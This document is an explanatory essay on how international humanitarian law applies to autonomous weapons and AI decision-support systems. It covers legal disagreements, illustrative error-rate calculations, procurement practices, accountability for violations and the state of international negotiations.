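IHL prohibits weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Everyone at the workshop would rule out a "predictably unpredictable" weapon, such as one that attacks everything that moves. They disagreed about weapons that keep learning in use. Several thought these unlawful in all circumstances, while a few replied that learning could make a weapon more reliable if the state first tested and reviewed its ability to learn. Goussac's 2019 post is closer to the stricter view, because she thought such learning would in effect invalidate the legal review.

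IHL requires users to know enough to foresee and limit the effects of an attack. The experts expected a commander to know what the weapon may strike, what triggers it, how the surroundings affect it, how to intervene, and how it may fail, but not to understand the code. The law does not require certainty, but Bruun and colleagues find no agreement on how much uncertainty it allows.

They also record more specific disagreements:

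| Question | Stricter reading | More permissive reading |
|---|---|---|
| What is a "specific military objective"? | One particular target | A class of targets, such as tanks |
| When must a person judge the attack? | Reasonably close to the use of force | Earlier, if technology and circumstances allow (United States, United Kingdom) |
| Must a person be able to intervene? | Yes, because attackers must cancel an attack that becomes unlawful | Not always, and a weapon may deactivate itself (Germany) |
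| What counts as an attack? | Every shot | Possibly a series of shots, while activation alone may not count (United States) |

The answer to the last question determines how often someone must make a legal assessment. Suppose a munition carries four small missiles and fires them over three hours. If each shot is a separate attack, each needs its own assessment, and a single one by the commander at launch is not enough. If the whole flight is one attack, a single assessment may be enough, as long as someone can cancel the attack when the facts change. In 2020 Goussac and her co-authors held that an attack begins when the user activates the weapon, because everything in its area that fits the target profile is then in danger. In 2023 she and her co-authors treated the starting point as open. The earliest they considered was when the activated weapon begins comparing sensor data with its target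 profile.

The stricter readings give civilians more protection, but some would outlaw weapons that forces already use with little controversy. For example, a rule that the user must identify one particular target in advance would be hard to meet with a ship's gun that fires at any incoming missile. The permissive readings allow such weapons but rely heavily on the user's forecast.

### Counting false targets

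A hypothetical munition searches for truck-mounted rocket launchers. In tests, its recogniser wrongly flags 2 in 100 civilian trucks, a much higher error rate than in the earlier review example. If the search area contains 50 civilian trucks and the munition examines each once, it should wrongly flag 50 × 0.02 = 1 on average. A commander who knows roughly where the launcher is could choose a smaller area and a shorter search time. If the munition then examines only 5 civilian trucks, the expected number of false targets falls to 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, or an average of one in every ten such missions.

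Supervision could achieve the same reduction. Suppose an operator watches the video and rejects nine out of ten false targets:

| Search | Operator | Expected strikes on civilian trucks | If the enemy jams the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 trucks | None | 1 | 1 |
| 50 trucks | Rejects 9 in 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 5 trucks | None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 trucks | Rejects 9 in 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The two arrangements that give 0.1 are not equally safe, because jamming cancels the benefit of the operator but not the benefit of the smaller search. The last column assumes that the munition continues alone when it loses contact. A fail-safe could make it abort instead, which would spare the trucks but let the enemy stop every mission by jamming the link.

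None of these figures determines whether the attack is lawful. Bruun and colleagues point out that IHL sets neither an accuracy threshold nor a maximum failure rate. The figures also count trucks rather than people, and a truck may carry gravel or a family. They leave out civilians standing beside a real launcher, whose expected injuries the commander must weigh against the military advantage of destroying it. The commander must also take feasible precautions, so even 0.1 could be too high if the commander could have waited an hour for a nearby market to close without losing the target.

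The error rate may not hold where the weapon is used. If local builders carry long pipes on the roofs of their trucks, the recogniser may flag far more than 2% of those trucks. And a correct match doesn't prove that the target is lawful, because the crew may be surrendering beside the launcher.

The calculation is still useful for comparing options. If both searches would probably find the launcher, a commander who chose the larger one would struggle to show that they had taken every feasible precaution.

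### What international rules should contain

In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues recommended that states base any new rules on the three kinds of control. The rules should limit particular types of AWS and the circumstances of their use, and require supervision. They should describe what people must do and avoid technical detail, which would soon be out of date. For example, a rule that limits how long a weapon can stay in the air applies regardless of the weapon's software. The recommendations leave open whether states should adopt a treaty, non-binding standards or guidance on good practice.

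In a two-tier agreement, states could prohibit weapons that would be too unpredictable under any set of controls, and use the controls to limit the rest. They would still face a political choice about whether to prohibit all weapons that target people. The 2020 report treats these weapons as especially troubling ethically but does not call for a ban on them.

Human Rights Watch (2020) argued that fully autonomous weapons are unacceptable and that states should ban them by treaty. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president together called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross", according to *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. On this view, a list of controls could do harm, because a government could follow it and present an unacceptable weapon as a responsible one.

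The history of landmines lends some support to that worry, because states kept laying them for decades while relying on controls that did not work. The ICRC also reports that forces have generally used AWS against military objects where no civilians were present, often under supervision, but that limits on where AWS are used and what they target are now loosening.

However, refusing to specify controls would not take existing weapons out of service, and civilians near them need protection before any ban takes effect. Controls can also rule a weapon out, since no AWS can meet a requirement that a human choose each target in attacks on people. The objection is stronger against controls that exist only as national policy, which a government can relax in wartime without breaking a treaty, so it is a good reason to make the limits binding.

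Goussac's later work concentrates on how states could reach agreement. The main recommendation in 2023 was that states discuss concrete scenarios, because general arguments about AWS keep ending in "it depends on the context". SIPRI then ran an exercise with hypothetical weapons to work out what a two-tier approach might contain (SIPRI 2024). In July 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, published its own collection of scenarios, which Puscas (2026) presents in *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* as a reference for national and international discussions.

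Some campaigners think states have discussed enough. In a paper summarised in Article 36's *New analysis*, Elizabeth Minor argues that states already have a strong basis for negotiating a treaty. Scenarios need not delay a treaty, since negotiators could use them to test draft rules. But a state that opposes binding rules can always ask for more study.

Blanchard and Goussac (2025) discuss the choice of forum and process in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They describe limited progress after more than a decade of talks, because states are divided over definitions, the kind of regulation and how to proceed. The CCW's expert group remained the main forum, but new processes and hybrid approaches were gaining ground. SIPRI presented the report as a realistic overview of possible next steps before the group's mandate ended in 2026. Writing without Goussac in the opinion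 piece *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard urged governments to be more open about what they want from the process.

Delegates at the talks in Geneva could discuss the truck example and say whether they would allow the search with 5 trucks and no operator. If some refused, others could ask them whether a lower error rate would change their minds. A delegation that still refused at zero errors would be objecting to the absence of human judgement, and better technology could not meet that objection.

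## How to buy military AI lawfully and know who answers for it

Limits on a weapon's use work only if the weapon allows for them. An operator cannot veto a strike if the software has no veto function, and a legal reviewer cannot examine test data that the supplier is free to withhold. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, argue that states often make the decisive choices when they buy a system, including how far users can interpret its output, how people supervise it and how the supplier maintains it.

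International law has few rules on buying weapons. Apart from treaties that ban the acquisition of particular weapons, the main one is the duty to carry out an Article 36 review. Goussac and Boulanin take the rest of their standard from policy statements that the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, NATO and others have adopted since 2019. These call for reliable and traceable systems, less bias and human responsibility. Much of the report's advice therefore rests on political commitments, which a government can neglect without breaking a treaty. The report draws on public documents, interviews and a closed workshop, and the Canadian and Dutch defence ministries paid for it. It explains well why the purchase matters, but it gives no example of better contract terms preventing an unlawful attack.

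### The six phases of a purchase

Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical purchase into six phases, which often overlap and repeat for software. The table applies the phases to an invented example in which an army wants software that searches drone video for rocket launchers and ranks them as possible targets.

| Phase | A question for the army |
|---|---|
| Assessment of operational requirements | Would more analysts do the job as well? |
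| Specification of technical requirements | How many civilian lorries may the software flag by mistake, and in what terrain? |
| Search for suppliers and call for tenders | Which suppliers will let the army test their product? |
| Evaluation, negotiation and selection | Does the software perform as claimed in the army's own trials? |
| Contract and delivery management | Who may change the software, and who approves the change? |
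| Review | Do results in service still match the trials? |

At the specification phase, the buyer has to write requirements that are explicit, testable and suitable for a contract. Rather than asking for "reliable" software, for example, the army could require that, on video from the region where it expects to fight, the software flags no more than 2 in 1,000 civilian lorries and shows the operator the images behind each flag. Goussac and Boulanin want states to publish their expectations on error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and testing, so that suppliers can design for them. The ministry must choose these figures itself, since IHL sets none. Requirements are harder to add later: if the ministry forgets to ask for a record of every recommendation, the winning design may have no way to keep one.

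The contract settles what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who bears which risks. Goussac and Boulanin would use it to get the documents that legal reviewers need and to require new assessments as the system changes. Such terms matter especially for "AI as a service", in which the supplier keeps updating the model, usually through a cloud platform, and the buyer never receives a finished product. In the example, the army could require the supplier to get its consent before changing the model and to keep every old version, so that investigators could rerun the version in use at the time of an incident. Some suppliers will charge more for such terms or refuse them, to protect trade secrets.

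### What goes wrong when buying speeds up

Armed forces are under pressure to buy faster. The American F-35 fighter took about 15 years from concept to first delivery, while Palantir and Anduril, two US defence technology companies, told a British parliamentary committee that AI firms measure product timelines in weeks or months. Goussac and Boulanin set three requirements for buyers, however fast they move. Buyers should question whether they need the capability, keep an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims, and keep clear lines of responsibility for each decision. The report's three national cases help show how buyers can fail to meet each requirement, though Goussac and Boulanin do not present them as typical.

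Questioning the need for a system includes asking whether something without AI would do and whether the force can realistically use the system within the law. Ukraine set up Brave1, a state programme for defence technology, in April 2023. On its online market, military units choose from more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones and AI surveillance systems, and buy them directly. Units know their own problems, and some urgently needed drones that could continue an attack after Russian jamming had cut the link to the operator. But a unit that starts from a catalogue chooses from what companies already sell. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, Goussac warned that leaving purchases to individual units can bypass the officials who know enough about AI to recognise exaggerated claims about it. Products on Brave1 reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review, but little about it is public.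 Even a thorough review before listing could not establish whether a particular unit needs the product, or whether the unit will use it in a field or a town.

Independent testing is most at risk when a programme has a fixed deadline. In August 2023 the US defence department launched Replicator, which aimed to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, although such purchases usually take several years. The department used a type of agreement that bypasses the normal federal purchasing rules, but its directive on autonomous weapons still required rigorous and realistic testing. Goussac and Boulanin found no public explanation of how the department would fit that testing into the shorter timetable.

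Software updates are a serious problem because a supplier can release them faster than an army can test them. Suppose a supplier claims that its software mistakes at most 1 in 1,000 civilian lorries for launchers. If the army tries it on 300 lorries and sees no mistakes, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 100, ten times the claimed rate. Confirming the claim with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. At 100 realistic trials a week, that takes 30 weeks. A supplier that updates the model every four weeks will have done so seven times by then.

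Simulations and recorded video would shorten the work, though they may leave out the conditions that cause mistakes. The army could also freeze the model until the trials end, but in a war an opponent may find a countermeasure within months and leave soldiers depending on software that no longer works.

Britain's Integrated Procurement Model of 2024 allows at most five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones. Forces receive a minimum usable version early, and the ministry improves it based on experience. The model also adds expert checks at the start of a programme, which Goussac and Boulanin cite as an example of how to clarify responsibility. But those checks cannot settle who should approve later versions. If engineers retrain the software, a project manager accepts the update and a unit then uses it for a new task, each may assume that somebody else considered the legal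 effect. One remedy would be to have a named official approve every version and the uses it is fit for.

Britain already has some of what it needs to buy military AI lawfully and know who answers for it. Each military command has a senior officer for responsible AI, and in November 2025 the Ministry of Defence launched a trial platform, the AI Model Arena, to test models against its own benchmarks. But the procurement model doesn't explain how commitments on responsible AI should affect a purchase. Sari and Evans (2026) also find in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that the ministry has published detailed ethical guidance on military AI but "remarkably little" on the law.

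### Software that advises on targets

The procurement report covers AI for intelligence, command and cyber operations as well as weapons, but not for support functions such as logistics and personnel management. This broad scope is useful because software can contribute to an unlawful attack even if it doesn't control a weapon.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon system (AWS) operates only when a force carries out an attack, whereas decision-support systems can also help to draw up target lists beforehand and assess the damage afterwards. If an AWS mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it will attack that person unless something intervenes. The same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it.

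That human step is a real safeguard, but the software also influences the person who provides it. An officer has little reason to ask about a school that the screen leaves out, and faster recommendations leave less time to find out who else is near the target. As with remote-controlled weapons, approving recommendations without checking them can turn the software into an AWS in practice. Some equipment can also change category when its mode is changed. A Patriot air-defence battery leaves the decision to fire to its operator in manual mode, but engages the target by itself in "auto-fire" mode. A buyer therefore needs to specify which modes a system has, who may change them and whether it connects directly to a weapon.

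Article 36 covers only some of this software. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC holds that states must review decision-support systems that form part of a weapon platform or influence how forces use weapons. Like Buchan's definition, this covers programs that rank targets. It usually doesn't cover programs for supply planning, conflict forecasting or general wargaming. A program that summarises intercepted messages is harder to classify, because an army may buy it for general intelligence work and analysts may later use its summaries to put people on a target list. Blanchard and Bruun write that states and experts have not yet addressed the question systematically.

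A ministry can avoid part of this uncertainty by applying its purchasing rules to all such software, whatever its legal category. It can require records of what the software recommended and what the user did next, and it can test users for automation bias. In the launcher example, the army could insert deliberate mistakes into a trial and count how many the officers catch.

### Who answers for a violation

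In their 2021 report, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac list being able to trace an attack back to those responsible as one of three conditions for lawful use. Traceability matters for both state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility, which have different tests.

A state answers for violations of IHL by its armed forces, and may have to pay compensation, even if nobody has identified a guilty soldier. But harm to civilians does not prove a violation, because forces that took all feasible precautions may still have made a reasonable mistake. In a criminal case, the prosecutor has to prove a particular person's actions and state of mind. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, although some courts have accepted recklessness. Commanders can also be guilty if they knew, or should have known, about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them.

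Suppose the army's new software flags a farm lorry as a rocket launcher. An operator approves the target after 15 seconds, and a missile kills the driver. Four people contributed to the mistake:

- An engineer at the supplier had lowered the score at which the software reports a launcher, so that it would miss fewer of them.
- A procurement official had accepted this update without new trials.
- The commander had told operators to clear 240 recommendations an hour.
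- The operator trusted the software and did not look closely at the image.

The operator believed the lorry was a launcher and so probably did not intend to attack a civilian. If the operator committed no crime, a court cannot convict the commander of failing to prevent one, though it could still examine the commander's own order. The engineer and the official did not help choose the target, and nothing suggests that either wanted or expected an attack on civilians. The state is in a weaker position because its forces had to do everything feasible to verify the target, and it would struggle to argue that 15 seconds was enough.

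Blanchard and Bruun write that fault is hard to trace in such cases because many people make decisions over a system's life that affect the outcome (the "many hands" problem) and because many AI models are opaque. Decision-support systems can make tracing even harder, because a mistake may enter the process long before anyone plans an attack. Marta Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, not Goussac, wrote SIPRI's separate October 2022 report on accountability for violations involving AWS, *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

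Good purchasing can at least preserve the evidence that investigators of the lorry strike would need: the software version, its reporting threshold, the trial results, the image that the operator saw and the name of whoever accepted the update. Even full records might not lead to a conviction, because they might show that four people made separate mistakes, none of them criminal. The same can happen after an air strike that relied on a mistaken human report, but AI spreads the relevant decisions among more people, some of whom work for a company.

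### How far to rely on industry

The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) points out that IHL sets legal standards without prescribing technical solutions, so it is largely left to engineers to implement those standards. Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, argues that states need a shared framework for responsible industry behaviour because companies make important design choices long before deployment. Many governments now want military AI to be "lawful by design". The phrase can mean programming legal rules into the system, reviewing the design early or holding companies to certain standards, depending on who uses it.

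In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, a May post for the ICRC, Bruun and Goussac (2026) support considering IHL at the design stage but warn governments not to leave this to their suppliers. They doubt that most companies have the expertise to turn IHL into technical requirements. As evidence, they note that the websites and recruitment pages of companies including Palantir, Anthropic and BAE Systems hardly mention IHL. This evidence is weak, since a company may employ IHL lawyers without advertising it, but it does suggest that few suppliers treat IHL expertise as a selling point.

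Bruun and Goussac's other two arguments are stronger. The first is that good design cannot make every use lawful, because compliance also depends on where and how people use the system. The second is that IHL applies primarily to states. A contract can make a supplier pay for a defect, but it cannot transfer the state's duty to respect the law. They conclude that states must be able to verify suppliers' claims themselves or through trusted third parties.

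Many AI products also need monitoring and updates from the supplier while forces are using them. In SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), Bruun and Bo expect suppliers to be most involved where armed forces lack the technical knowledge to manage a system. This involvement creates risks for the companies too, because their staff and property may lose legal protection from attack in some circumstances. In 2026, Iran struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that also provided many civilian services.

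A government that depends on a supplier's knowledge may also let the supplier influence the rules. Goussac and Boulanin see this danger in individual purchases, where a company that works closely with the government can shape the requirement that its product then meets. In SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), Blanchard and Bruun describe a similar danger in international talks. By regulatory capture they mean that companies gain undue influence over policies, norms and standards. They argue that keeping governance decisions in states' hands alone, as states have insisted on doing, does not guarantee independent judgement if officials know too little to question what companies tell them.

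Keeping companies out, though, could lead officials to write rules that no engineer could apply or test. It is better for companies to explain what is technically possible and for states to decide what is acceptable. In the launcher example, the supplier can report that a higher threshold would halve the false alarms but miss one launcher in ten. Whether to accept that trade-off is a military and legal decision, and the ministry needs its own testers to check the supplier's figures.

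### The wider talks on military AI

The CCW talks concern AWS, so states discuss other military AI elsewhere. One forum is the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which began in 2023 and also include companies, academics and campaigners. Spain hosted the third summit on 4–5 February 2026, as SIPRI reported. The summit's outcome document urges states to work more closely with industry to put principles of responsible use into practice.

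The other main forum is the UN General Assembly. On 30 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution that provides for structured dialogues on military AI in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. States have not yet agreed what the dialogues should produce. Blanchard and Bruun wrote in 2025 that states could add decision-support systems to the talks on AWS, start a separate process for them, or cover them only within broader discussions of military AI. The first option now looks unlikely, since the CCW expert group's 2026 report leaves decision support out. The new dialogues could take up the subject, but Blanchard and Bruun caution that broad discussions tend to produce general principles and few measures against the particular risks of such software.

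Goussac and Boulanin want procurement on the international agenda so that states can learn from one another and develop a common vocabulary. According to SIPRI, they and an officer from Canada's defence department presented their report to delegates at the CCW talks in March 2026. In September SIPRI brought officials and companies to Stockholm to compare how they handle IHL during design and purchase. SIPRI (2026) plans to turn this work into recommendations on guidance for industry. States could make progress here without first agreeing on a treaty. If ten countries asked a supplier for test records and a say over updates on the same terms, the supplier would find it harder to refuse them than to refuse one small country.
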